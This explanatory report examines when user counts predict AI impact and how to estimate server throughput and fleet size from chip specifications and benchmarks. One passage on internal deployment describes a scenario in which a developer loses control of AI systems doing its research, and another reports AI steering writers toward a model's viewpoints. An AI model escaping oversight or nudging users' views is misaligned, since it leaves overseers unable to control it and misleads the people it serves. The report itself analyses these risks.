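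Dong and Yakura also had three models write metaphors while role-playing the real participants. Every set the models wrote was less varied than every set people wrote, including the set people wrote using ideas from an AI. Text could therefore become more uniform as agents write more of it without a human author, even if the number of users doesn't grow.

If two people's writing becomes more alike only when both take ideas from the same model, sameness would grow with the square of adoption. At 10% adoption, 1% of pairs of writers would be affected, and at 50%, 25% would be, so five times as many users would produce 25 times as much sameness. No experiment has tested this curve directly, but a study of 2,200 college admissions essays is consistent with it. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) found that each additional human essay added more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay,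 so the gap between the two groups widens as more essays are added.

All these experiments compare AI help with no help, but real users choose among several models and prompt them differently. Sameness also isn't always harmful. Sourati and colleagues analysed 880,000 texts and found that AI made the writing more uniform and less complex but left its core content unchanged. More uniform scientific abstracts, for example, may do little harm. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) reviews more concerning research, which found that AI can also steer writers toward the viewpoints a model tends to express.

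The evidence on decisions is thinner and more theoretical. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) modelled employers who can rank applicants with a shared algorithm or with their own judgment. Even where the algorithm is more accurate for any one employer, the employers can end up with worse hires overall when they all use it. A shared model can also concentrate wrong rejections on the same applicants. If ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants, independently of each other, the chance that all ten reject a given good applicant is 1 in 10 billion. If all ten rely on one model that gives the same answer every time, the chance is 1 in 10, even though the total number of wrong rejections is the same.

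### Large effects from few users

For some harms, an assessor can learn almost nothing from the number of users. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The ransom demands sometimes exceeded $500,000. Three months later, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described a group that Anthropic believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude against roughly thirty targets and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work.

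In the formula, these are cases with a tiny number of users and an enormous effect per use. Averaging them over everyone who talks to Claude would give a number close to zero that describes nobody. It is better to give such users a line of their own:

expected harm = capable users who intend harm × chance that the model lets them succeed × damage per success

Reach still has some effect on this, because a service open to everyone will include more criminals than one open to a hundred vetted companies, but the effect is far from proportional. Skilled attackers look for useful tools and are likely to be among the early users, so the next hundred million people, who mostly want help with homework and emails, would add few of them. The model's capabilities, how well its safeguards work, and the type of user all matter more than reach. For example, a strong hacking model may do more good than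 harm if only trusted defenders can use it, but would do more harm than good in the hands of a criminal group.

Hardware controls are a weak defence here too, and Sastry and colleagues give specialised military AI as another case that will probably need different tools.

### Models that only their developer uses

A developer can run a model for months before releasing it to the public, and some models never leave the company. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports a measured effect of such internal use. AlphaEvolve, an agent that writes and improves algorithms, had very few users at the time, but Google used it to find a better way of assigning jobs to machines in its data centers. The new method recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

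The larger concern is AI that speeds up AI research. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, describes two ways this could go wrong. A company with no outside customers could still lose control of systems that do much of its research, or gain great power before governments noticed.

A user count may eventually capture much of the impact of internal use, because that impact reaches the world later, through products. This is probably true of AlphaEvolve's savings, which make services cheaper to run. But in the scenarios that Stix and colleagues describe, the damage would occur before the impact reached users through products.

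User counts can't show any of this, but compute use might. Only about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 served users. An assessor should ask how much of the rest is used to run finished models rather than train new ones, what those models are allowed to do without a person's approval, and how much of the company's research they do.

### Availability is not adoption

Reach can also overstate impact. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, even if the models improve quickly. They separate four steps: researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, people start using the products, and organisations rearrange their work around them. Most of the economic effect comes from the last step, which can happen only as fast as managers, regulators and habits allow.

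Their main precedent is electricity. Factory owners who simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners redesigned their buildings around many small motors and retrained their workers.

They also show how a headline about reach can mislead. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it rarely, and it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5% of all work hours. If AI makes those hours 25% more productive, the formula gives:

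- low estimate: 0.5% × 25% = 0.125% more output per hour across the economy
- high estimate: 3.5% × 25% = 0.875%

The survey predates most agents, so its percentages are surely out of date, but its method is still sound. To estimate an effect on work, an assessor should count hours rather than people.

Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project reply in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that individuals bring AI into slow institutions without waiting for permission. A hospital may take years to approve an AI system while its doctors already ask a chatbot about their patients. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) predicts AI workers that can join a company much as a remote employee does, which would let firms skip the redesign that electricity required. Another reply is that AI research may not have to wait for outside adoption, since developers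 are the first to use their own systems.

The growth in use supports the critics' view better than the electricity comparison does. ChatGPT reached more than a billion weekly users in under four years, and API traffic has grown even faster, a sign that businesses are building models into their products. But Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly answer that token counts measure activity, and a company can use many tokens without changing how it works.

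Their argument is strongest for productivity in large, regulated organisations. It is much less reassuring about cyberattacks or emotional dependence, because criminals and lonely teenagers can use AI without a committee's approval.

### A test for using reach as a proxy

Four questions are usually enough to determine whether a model's user count can serve as a proxy for its impact. An assessor should ask them about one effect at a time, because the user count can be a good proxy for one effect of a model but not for another.

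1. **Would most of the effect remain if the thousand most consequential users left?** If so, reach is a reasonable guide. If the effect would almost vanish, capability, safeguards and the type of user will predict more.
2. **Is the effect per use steady?** Compare the rate across two dates, two model versions and two kinds of user. If it varies more than the user count does, measure the rate first.
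3. **Is there a baseline?** Without an estimate of what would have happened anyway, multiplying gives the number of people exposed, and the report should call it that.
4. **Would the effect shrink if the same people used ten unrelated models?** If so, what matters is the share of people or decisions that depend on one model.

| Effect | What predicts it best |
|---|---|
| A common factual error spreading | People who see and believe the answer |
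| Harm to users in crisis | Number of such users × the model's failure rate |
| Sameness in writing | Share of writers who take ideas from one model |
| Higher productivity | Hours of assisted work × gain per hour |
| Serious cyberattacks | Capability, safeguards, and which attackers have access |
| Faster AI research | Capability, and compute assigned to internal use |

The first four rows all include reach in some form, but never as a plain count of users. For the last two, an assessor would learn almost nothing about the danger from finding that a model had only 200 users.

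## How to calculate what one server can handle

A server's throughput is the number of tokens it produces per second across all its users. An assessor needs this number to work out how many chips are needed to meet the demand for tokens. Data sheets don't list it because it depends on the model, the length of the prompts and how fast answers must appear. But a short calculation from the chips' published speeds gives the right order of magnitude, and public tests show how much to reduce the result.

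### Prefill and decoding

A model answers a request in two stages. The first, prefill, processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel. The second, decoding, generates the answer one token at a time, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 1,000 passes through the model.

To choose the next token, the model compares the current token with every earlier one in the conversation, an operation called attention. This requires two lists of numbers for each earlier token, a key and a value. The server calculates them once and keeps them in the KV cache. Without the cache, it would have to reprocess the entire conversation for every new token.

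In both stages, the chips move data from memory to their arithmetic circuits and do arithmetic on it. During prefill, they load the model's weights once and apply them to thousands of tokens, so the arithmetic usually takes longer than moving the data. During decoding, they load the same weights to produce a single token for each user, so the arithmetic is quick and the circuits are idle most of the time until more data arrives from memory.

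Operators reduce this waste by decoding many requests together in a batch, so each reading of the weights serves all of them. Batching doesn't reduce the work of reading the KV cache, since each conversation has its own.

### The formulas

Epoch AI assumes that the chips can do arithmetic and move data simultaneously, so the slower of the two determines how long a stage takes:

time = the larger of (arithmetic time, data-moving time)

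The arithmetic has two parts. Each weight that the model uses for a token costs one multiplication and one addition, and attention adds an amount that grows with the length of the text:

FLOP per token, weights = 2 × active parameters

FLOP per token, attention = 2 × (key length + value length) × tokens of context × heads × layers

A parameter is a weight, and the active parameters are the ones the model uses for a given token. Heads are the separate comparisons that each layer of the network makes. Dividing each part of the arithmetic by the chips' speed at the number precision it uses gives a time per token, and multiplying that by the number of tokens gives the arithmetic time.

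For decoding, the data that the chips must move at each step is

bytes per step = total parameters × bytes per parameter + batch × tokens of context × KV bytes per token

Dividing by memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chips read their memory, gives the data-moving time. Finally,

throughput = batch × output tokens per request / time to finish the batch

A common error is to use the same parameter count for arithmetic and memory reads. The amount of arithmetic depends on the active parameters, but with a large batch the chips read nearly all the parameters. Context length grows as the model writes, so the calculation should use the average during decoding, which is 8,500 tokens for a prompt of 8,000 and an answer of 1,000. Epoch AI's text at one point defines this average as half the sum of the prompt and answer lengths, which would be 4,500, but its calculation correctly uses 8,500.

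### Kimi K2.6 on a 72-chip rack

Epoch AI applied these formulas in May 2026 to Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The model has 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. The server is a GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked Nvidia chips that can together perform 720 × 10^15 FLOP per second in 4-bit arithmetic and read 576 terabytes per second from memory. Each request has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, and B is the number of requests in the batch.

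1. **Prefill arithmetic.** The weights require 2 × 32 billion × 8,000 = 5.1 × 10^14 FLOP per request, which takes 0.71 milliseconds (ms). Attention brings this to about 1 ms, so the batch needs 1B ms.
2. **Prefill data.** At 4 bits each, the weights occupy 500 gigabytes, which the rack reads in about 0.9 ms. Writing the KV cache, 280 megabytes per request, adds only 0.0005B ms.
3. **Decoding arithmetic.** All 1,000 output tokens together take about 0.3 ms per request.
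4. **Decoding data.** The rack reads the 500 gigabytes of weights again at each of 1,000 steps, which takes 868 ms whatever the batch size. Each request adds about 0.5 ms for reading its own KV cache.

A server could finish all the prefill before it began decoding, but its memory would then be nearly idle in the first stage and its arithmetic circuits in the second. With a technique called chunked prefill, it instead adds pieces of waiting prompts to the decoding steps of earlier requests. The total time is then the larger of all the arithmetic and all the data movement, which Epoch AI gives as

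time = the larger of (1.5B, 869 + 0.5B) ms

With one request, the rack produces about 1,150 tokens per second. With 100 requests sharing the same 869 ms of weight-reading, throughput rises to 109,000 tokens per second. At 869 requests, reading memory and doing the arithmetic take equal time, and throughput reaches 667,000. Beyond that, each extra request adds 1.5 ms of arithmetic and 1,000 tokens of output, so throughput stays the same and every user's answer takes longer.

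The 1.5 in this formula appears to be an error. It includes 0.5 ms of decoding arithmetic per request, but Epoch AI's own derivation and the formulas above both give 0.3 ms. With 0.3 ms, throughput levels off at a higher value, and it does so at about 1,090 requests instead of 870.

Epoch AI's headline results also differ, at 610,000 tokens per second in one place and 640,000 in another. A footnote largely explains the difference from the simple formula. Chunked prefill works well for arithmetic with the weights, but the server has to do much of the attention work separately. Per request, the weights take 0.71 + 0.09 = 0.80 ms across the two stages, attention during prefill takes about 0.29 ms, and reading the KV cache takes 0.5 ms, for a total of 1.59 ms.

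| Version of the calculation | Time per extra request | Highest throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Simple formula as printed | 1.5 ms | 667,000 tokens/s |
| Simple formula with 0.3 ms of decoding arithmetic | 1.3 ms | 769,000 tokens/s |
| Attention counted separately | 1.59 ms | 629,000 tokens/s |

The last row falls between Epoch AI's two figures. Any of these figures would do as an ideal value, because they differ from each other by much less than real servers fall short of them.

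### Marking the ideal down

Epoch AI compared its formulas with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same core architecture, on Nvidia chips. The formulas best matched both the wait for the first token and the time per token after that when Epoch AI assumed the chips reached 65% of their stated arithmetic speed and 30% of their stated memory speed, with a fixed delay of 5 ms at every step. These corrections lowered its estimate for the rack from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens per second.

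The corrections also change where throughput levels off. The table's corrected columns divide arithmetic time by 0.65 and data-moving time by 0.30, then add 5 ms for each of the 1,000 steps. Both versions use 0.3 ms of decoding arithmetic.

| Requests at once | Ideal tokens/s | Ideal, per user | Corrected tokens/s | Corrected, per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 109,000 | 1,088 | 12,000 | 124 |
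| 870 | 667,000 | 767 | 93,000 | 107 |
| 2,000 | 769,000 | 385 | 178,000 | 89 |
| 5,000 | 769,000 | 154 | 308,000 | 62 |
| 10,000 | 769,000 | 77 | 400,000 | 40 |

Throughput therefore levels off at around 870 requests only if the chips are perfect. On the corrected figures, a rack with 870 requests produces less than a quarter of what it could, and throughput is still rising at 5,000. The last row matches Epoch AI's figure of 400,000, but this is partly luck, because Epoch AI also includes speculative decoding, an efficiency technique that the table leaves out.

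Direct measurements are lower. The semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, a public set of tests that measures the same models on many kinds of chip. The firm's *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on Kimi K2.5* reports that each GB200 chip reached at most 12,587 tokens per second in April 2026, on requests almost the same length as Epoch AI's.

The 12,587 figure includes input tokens. In one test from the same results, 64 users received 29.3 tokens per second each, or 1,875 in total, yet the listed throughput was 4,021 per chip, more than all the users received together. With eight input tokens for each output token, 12,587 becomes about 1,400 output tokens per second per chip, or 101,000 for a rack of 72.

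This is a quarter of Epoch AI's corrected estimate. Part of the gap comes from the software, which was several months less mature than today's and did not use speculative decoding. The estimate is also an extrapolation. Epoch AI notes that the largest tests used far fewer chips than a full rack, and that its uncorrected model overestimated the test results by five times on average, though by less at high throughput. For this model and workload, an assessor should treat 100,000 output tokens per second as demonstrated and 400,000 as possible for a very well-tuned rack.

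The biggest simplification in Epoch AI's model is that it has no term for communication between chips. Kimi K2.5 is spread over many chips, which must exchange data about 120 times in each pass through the network. The time lost to this shows up in the model as poor memory efficiency. *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (Mazurek and Schreiber, 2025) calculates communication time separately. If the server can overlap communication with other work, it uses the larger of the two times; otherwise it adds them. This approach is better for comparing chips with different connections.

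### Longer prompts

If the prompt grows from 8,000 to 25,000 tokens, prefill arithmetic with the weights roughly triples, from 0.7 to 2.2 ms per request. Attention arithmetic grows about tenfold, from 0.3 to 2.8 ms, because there are three times as many tokens and the model compares each with three times as many others. Arithmetic therefore becomes the limit at a much smaller batch, about 200 requests with these rounded numbers and 130 in Epoch AI's fuller calculation.

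A rack with a lower leveling-off point fills up sooner and then produces less, so it isn't more efficient. In Epoch AI's corrected estimates, compared with 8,000-token prompts, the same chips generate about a third as many output tokens per second with 25,000-token prompts and a fortieth as many with 128,000-token prompts.

Those estimates assume that every prompt is new, which is rarely true of agents. A coding agent sends the model its whole history at each step, and nearly all of it is the same as in the previous step. If the server still has the KV cache from that step, it needs to prefill only the new tokens. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a test built from recorded Claude Code sessions. When the test was run on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large Chinese model, half of the requests had more than 88,000 input tokens, but the median output was 413. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf*,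 a similar test, inputs average about 27,000 tokens and the median output is about 150.

Reusing cached input can change the result several times over. For the Kimi rack with 128,000 input tokens, Epoch AI's efficiencies and a promised speed of 35 tokens per second per user, arithmetic limits output to roughly 7,000 tokens per second if every prompt is new. If the server can reuse 95% of each prompt, the arithmetic limit rises to more than 50,000, but memory speed then limits the rack to about 800 simultaneous requests and 28,000 tokens per second. An assessor dealing with agents should therefore ask the operator what share of input tokens comes from the cache.

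The server stores each conversation's history in a cache, which takes up 35 kilobytes per token. A 128,000-token conversation therefore needs 4.5 gigabytes, so the rack's 13.4 terabytes of memory could hold the weights and fewer than 3,000 such conversations. When the chips' own memory is full, operators move older parts of the cache to slower storage, first the server's ordinary memory and then disk.

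Quilici and colleagues saw this happen on two chips that differ mainly in memory. With 384 agent sessions running, a server of Nvidia's B300 chips already had 91% of the input tokens in the chips' own memory. The B200 has a third less memory. With about half as many sessions, it had only 73% of the input tokens there and fetched almost another 20% from ordinary memory.

### Model design and number precision

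Kimi K2.6 is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its main layers contains hundreds of small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. If the model used all of its 1 trillion parameters for every token, prefill arithmetic with the weights would take 22 ms per request instead of 0.71 ms.

The saving in memory traffic disappears as the batch grows, because different tokens need different experts. Kimi K2.5 has 384 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and uses 8 for each token. If the choice were random, the chips would read 2% of the experts for one request, 19% for 10 requests, and 88% for 100. Each user's share of the reading would be 1.9% of the full model with ten users and 0.1% with a thousand. Mixture-of-experts models are therefore cheap to run for many users but expensive for a small host, as Mazurek and Schreiber point out. In practice, some experts are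 used more often than others, and the chips that hold them can delay the rest.

The size of the KV cache also varies between models. Mazurek and Schreiber put it at 70 kilobytes per token for DeepSeek V3, 163 for Qwen3 32B and 516 for Llama 405B. Kimi K2.6 has the same compressed design as DeepSeek V3, and Epoch AI assumes half as many bytes per number, which gives the 35 kilobytes used above. With Llama's cache, the rack would read about 15 times as much for each request. However, the compression makes attention arithmetic during decoding three or four times as large.

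In Kimi K3, the successor to K2.6, three out of every four attention layers keep a fixed-size summary instead of an entry for every token, according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*. But to reuse old prompts, a server has to save copies of the summary as the conversation goes on, so memory use still grows with the conversation's length.

Precision is the number of bits the server uses for each number. Halving it halves the memory the weights occupy and the time needed to read them, and often doubles arithmetic speed, but it risks making the answers worse. Speed also depends on the number format. In SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 INT4 on Kimi K2.5/K2.6*, B200 chips peaked at about 3,900 tokens per second each with weights in NVFP4 and about 1,800 with weights in INT4, although both are 4-bit formats. The B200 can calculate directly in NVFP4 but has to convert INT4 weights first. Epoch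 AI lists INT4 weights among its settings but uses the chips' full 4-bit speed, so its ideal figure is too optimistic for a host that runs the model in INT4.

Nvidia's newest chips, Rubin, can work with weights of about 3 bits. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, calculate that this format would shrink Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights from roughly 1,490 to 1,090 gigabytes. They caution that it may not be as accurate as the 4-bit formats.

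### What software can add

Speculative decoding produces more than one token each time the server reads the weights. A small draft model guesses the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, keeping those that match what it would have generated. Epoch AI estimates that good versions triple decoding throughput at a given batch size. Speculative decoding doesn't speed up prefill, so the overall improvement is 1.6 to 2 times.

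Checking guesses takes extra arithmetic, which adds almost no time while the chips are waiting for data from memory but slows them down when arithmetic is already the limit. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports that on AMD's MI355X chips the technique tended to give worse results at high throughput. Multiplying a server's peak throughput by the gain that a vendor measured with a handful of users can therefore overstate what the server can handle.

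Many large operators run prefill and decoding on separate groups of chips. This prevents a long new prompt from interrupting answers already under way, and lets the operator tune each group for its task. Nvidia's *Kimi-K2.5 Feature-Stack Benchmark* combined this separation with speculative decoding, overflow storage for the KV cache, and software that sends each request to the chips that already hold its history. On long coding sessions, the combination gave about three times the throughput per chip of a basic setup. However, Nvidia was testing its own software, and few serious operators would use a setup that basic.

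Software improves quickly, so a test from a model's first weeks is a poor guide to what the same chips will do later in the year. Shan and colleagues found that throughput for DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200 chips rose from 300,000 to nearly 500,000 tokens per second per megawatt in about six weeks, with no change in hardware. On the MI355X, where the first version of the software barely worked, throughput rose more than a hundredfold in a month.

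### The speed promised to each user

An operator who promises faster answers has to run smaller batches, which sharply reduces the throughput of each chip. In one InferenceX configuration, raising the speed for each user from 25 to 260 tokens per second cut the throughput of each chip from 5,900 tokens per second to 200. The operator therefore needed about thirty times as many chips to serve the same number of tokens about ten times faster to each user.

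A test of newer hardware shows the same trade-off. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports results that the testing body MLCommons published in November for a Vera Rubin NVL72, the Rubin version of the 72-chip rack. With 1,536 simultaneous requests, the system produced 48,929 output tokens per second, or 31.9 per user. With five requests, it produced 804 tokens per second, or 160.9 per user.

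The wait before an answer begins differed even more. Nine users in ten saw their first token within 0.2 seconds when the system handled five requests, but within 9.2 seconds when it handled 1,536. Quilici and colleagues consider anything beyond 5 to 10 seconds borderline for a live service, so a customer-facing chatbot might not be able to run at this system's highest throughput.

The time needed to start and coordinate thousands of small jobs on the chips also limits speed, and more memory bandwidth doesn't reduce it. Epoch AI's 5 ms delay represents this overhead. SemiAnalysis calculates that an eight-chip B200 server can read memory fast enough to give a lone user of the model GLM-5 about 3,000 tokens per second. The best conventional result, on a GB300 rack, was 181, because the overhead takes up the rest of the time. TileRT, a program that merges these jobs into one, reached 340 tokens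 per second on a single eight-chip server, but it could handle only one request at a time.

An assessor needs to know what speed the service promises before looking up throughput figures. Epoch AI uses a minimum of 35 tokens per second, close to what several large services delivered when it checked.

### Comparing chips

Ratios between chips also depend on the speed. The measurements below are from SemiAnalysis' comparison page and its *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Chip comparison*, for Kimi models with about 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. Each figure is the total of input and output tokens per chip per second, so dividing by nine gives output alone.

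| Speed per user | B200, 8-chip servers | GB200, 72-chip rack | GB300, 72-chip rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63–64 tokens/s | 3,754 | 8,980 | 10,203 |
| 103 tokens/s | 1,594 | 1,545 | 1,685 |
| 141–143 tokens/s | 623 | 733 | 731 |

The B200 and GB200 belong to the same generation. The difference at 64 tokens per second comes mostly from the GB200's rack, whose internal links carry about 36 times as much data per chip as the network between separate B200 servers. These links let an operator spread the experts over more chips and run much larger batches. At 103 tokens per second, the GB200 has no advantage because batches are too small for this to help.

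These results also provide a second check on the corrected formula. At 64 tokens per second per user, the measured output of a GB200 rack works out to about 72,000 tokens per second, while the formula gives about 300,000. At 103 tokens per second per user, the figures are about 12,000 and roughly 100,000. The formula's estimates are therefore too high throughout, and the error is larger for fast services, although some of the gap may be because nobody has yet tuned a rack for those speeds. If there is a measurement for a similar model, prompt length and speed, an assessor should start from it and use the formula only to adjust it.

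The gap between generations is much wider. In SemiAnalysis' tests of the older model DeepSeek R1 at 8-bit precision, a GB300 did the work of a dozen H100s at moderate speed and of three dozen at high speed.

| Speed per user | H100, tokens/s per chip | GB300, tokens/s per chip | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 tokens/s | 739 | 8,703 | 12 |
| 71 tokens/s | 281 | 7,167 | 26 |
| 97 tokens/s | 154 | 5,528 | 36 |

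This undermines the H100-equivalent as a measure of serving capacity. By peak 8-bit speed, a GB300 counts as about 2.5 H100e, yet here it replaced at least twelve H100s. DeepSeek R1 is a large mixture-of-experts model, which benefits from a rack with fast links, and engineers have put less effort into tuning recent models for the H100. The ratio would be smaller for a model that fits comfortably on one older chip. For large models, though, one fleet can serve several times as many people as another with the same number of H100e.

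More memory can matter as much as more speed. The GB300 has 50% more memory than the GB200 but reads it no faster. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* compared the two running DeepSeek V4 Pro. The GB300's highest throughput was only about 18% greater, at roughly 10,000 tokens per second per chip compared with 8,500. At some intermediate speeds, however, its throughput was as much as 2.83 times the GB200's.

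Early results for Rubin need similar care. Ibarra and colleagues compared tests of Rubin by the cloud company CoreWeave with their own July 2026 measurements of the GB300, both on DeepSeek R1. Rubin delivered about twice the GB300's throughput per megawatt at speeds up to 100 tokens per second per user, and about four times near 200. At 300 it delivered 5.4 times as much, mostly because the GB300 performs badly at the edge of its range. Nvidia has since advertised up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt on coding agents. That may be accurate for the speed and workload Nvidia chose, but a service that promises 35 tokens per second should plan on closer to twice the GB300's throughput per megawatt.

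Chips from other makers are harder to compare because fewer tests cover them. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reports that Google's TPUv7 gave up to 50% more performance per dollar than the B200 and B300 on one 8-bit test. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) describes an index that Epoch AI introduced in November 2026, which scores chips for inference by memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. The index expresses the result in GB300 equivalents, which are a better starting point than H100e for estimating a mixed fleet's serving capacity.

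## How to estimate the fleet needed for millions of users

A fleet is all the chips assigned to a service. To estimate its size from the bottom up, an assessor divides the tokens users need each day by the tokens one chip can handle in a day, then adds chips for the busiest hour and for breakdowns. A top-down estimate starts from a developer's electricity use or spending and works back to chips. Doing both is useful because an assessor would want to know about most of the plausible reasons for a gap between the two estimates, which for OpenAI differ by as much as a factor of ten.

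### The calculation

Chips read prompts much faster than they write answers, so input and output each need their own term. A day has 86,400 seconds.

average chips = new input tokens per day / (86,400 × input tokens per chip per second) + output tokens per day / (86,400 × output tokens per chip per second)

New input tokens are those the server can't find in its cache. The average then has to grow to cover the busiest hour:

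fleet = average chips × (busiest hour / average hour) / (highest load allowed × share of chips working)

The maximum allowed load is below 100% because requests arrive in bursts, and users would have to wait if the fleet were completely full. The formula has no separate term for the promised response speed, so the rates used in it should be measured at that speed.

### One day at DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek has published enough data to check this calculation against a real service. Its *DeepSeek-V3/R1 Inference System Overview* (2025) covers all web, app and API requests to the V3 and R1 models in the 24 hours from noon on February 27, 2025, Beijing time.

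| Tokens | Whole day | Per chip per second |
|---|---|---|
| Input found in the cache | 342 billion | 2,180 |
| New input | 266 billion | 1,700 |
| Output | 168 billion | 1,070 |

The last column is the day's total divided by 86,400 seconds and by the number of chips. DeepSeek used an average of 226.75 servers with eight chips each, or 1,814 chips. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with the same peak 8-bit speed but slower links between chips.

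Each user received 20 to 22 tokens per second. The fleet generated 1.94 million tokens per second, so it was generating about 93,000 answers at any moment, or 51 per chip.

DeepSeek read prompts and wrote answers on separate groups of servers. DeepSeek gives the average rates as 73,700 input tokens per second for each server that read prompts, including tokens from the cache, and 14,800 output tokens per second for each server that wrote answers. With these rates, the calculation gives:

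- **reading:** 608 billion / (86,400 × 73,700) = 95.5 servers
- **writing:** 168 billion / (86,400 × 14,800) = 131.4 servers

The sum is 226.9 servers, almost exactly the number DeepSeek reported. The match is too close to count as independent evidence, since DeepSeek probably calculated the rates from the same totals. But it does show that the rates are averages over the whole day, including slow hours. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes the input rate as each chip's peak. That can't be right, because the average would then be lower and DeepSeek would have needed more servers than it used.

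DeepSeek's cache supplied 56.3% of input tokens, and each chip that processed prompts handled 4,026 new tokens per second. Without the cache, DeepSeek would have needed about 1,750 of these chips instead of 764 to process all 608 billion input tokens at that rate. Its average fleet would have been 2,800 chips, 54% larger than it was.

At its busiest, the service used 278 servers (2,224 chips), which is 1.23 times the average. This ratio may understate the peak in demand, because DeepSeek ran the models on all its available servers during the daytime peak. It may have had no more to add, and users may have waited longer instead. The figures also cover only one Thursday and Friday. The peak could be sharper for a service whose users mostly live in one country and flatter for one with users all over the world.

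DeepSeek moved chips to research and training at night. It estimated that serving cost $87,072 for the day, based on an average of 1,814 chips × 24 hours × $2 per chip-hour. A company with no other use for the chips at night would have paid $106,752 to keep 2,224 of them all day.

### From a benchmark to a working service

Few developers publish data like this, so an assessor must usually start from a benchmark. In May 2025 the developers of SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, used 96 rented H100s to try to match DeepSeek's performance. SGLang Team's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 52,300 input and 22,300 output tokens per second per eight-chip server, with prompts of about 2,000 tokens.

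At those rates, and assuming cached tokens take no compute, DeepSeek would need 146 servers to serve its traffic, 59 for reading and 87 for writing. It used an average of 226.75, or 1.55 times as many. Much of the difference probably comes from text length, because DeepSeek's chips had to use an average of 4,989 tokens of context for each token they wrote. Real traffic also rises and falls, while a benchmark keeps the chips busy throughout. One case isn't enough to set a general correction, but an estimate taken straight from a benchmark is likely to be too low, even before adjusting for the busiest hour.

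A hypothetical service has 10 million daily users who each send ten messages a day. An average message has 2,000 input tokens, half of them cached, and 500 output tokens. At the rates in the SGLang test, the service would need the following number of H100s.

| Step | Calculation | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Reading new input | 100 billion / (86,400 × 6,540) | 177 |
| Writing output | 50 billion / (86,400 × 2,790) | 207 |
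| Average need | 177 + 207 | 384 |
| Busiest hour at 1.5 times the average | × 1.5 | 577 |
| Load of at most 80% | / 0.8 | 721 |
| 5% of chips out of service | / 0.95 | 759 |

The final fleet is about twice the average need. If the estimate starts from a rate like DeepSeek's, which already includes slow hours and spare capacity, applying the 80% in full would count some of that allowance twice.

One broken chip can take many working chips out of service. DeepSeek spread one copy of its model over 144 chips for writing answers. If each chip has a 99.9% chance of working at a given moment, the chance that all 144 are working is 0.999^144, or 87%. Unless the software can work around a broken chip, the other 143 must stop too. The operator should therefore count the groups that are out of service rather than the broken chips.

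Speed can affect fleet size more than any of these adjustments. Based on SemiAnalysis's tests of DeepSeek R1, raising the speed for each user from 54 to 100 tokens per second would require 3.7 times as many H100s for the hypothetical service, but only a third more chips if it ran on GB200 racks. DeepSeek's own fleet was small partly because its service ran at 20 to 22 tokens per second, well below the 35 that Epoch AI treats as the minimum users accept.

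### OpenAI's fleet from its electricity use

OpenAI has disclosed that its computing capacity drew 0.2 gigawatts (GW) of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. It hasn't published a day's data on traffic and server use, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts the power figures into a number of chips. A simplified version of the conversion takes three steps.

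1. **Decide what the power figure covers.** Epoch AI thinks it is 90% likely that OpenAI meant only the computing equipment. If the figure also includes cooling and other building needs, the fleet is much smaller, at just over 1 million H100e.
2. **Find the power per chip.** An H100 needs about 1,453 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment. A GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e.
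3. **Estimate the mix of chips.** Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's purchases followed Nvidia's sales, which gives about 1.5 chips of the H100's generation for each newer one. This mix provides 945 H100e per megawatt.

Multiplying 1,900 megawatts by 945 H100e per megawatt gives 1.8 million H100e. Epoch AI's full model, which also includes older, less efficient A100 chips, gives the earlier figure of 1.74 million. The total depends heavily on the chip mix, since the same power would run 1.3 million H100e if all the chips were H100s and 2.3 million if they were all GB200s.

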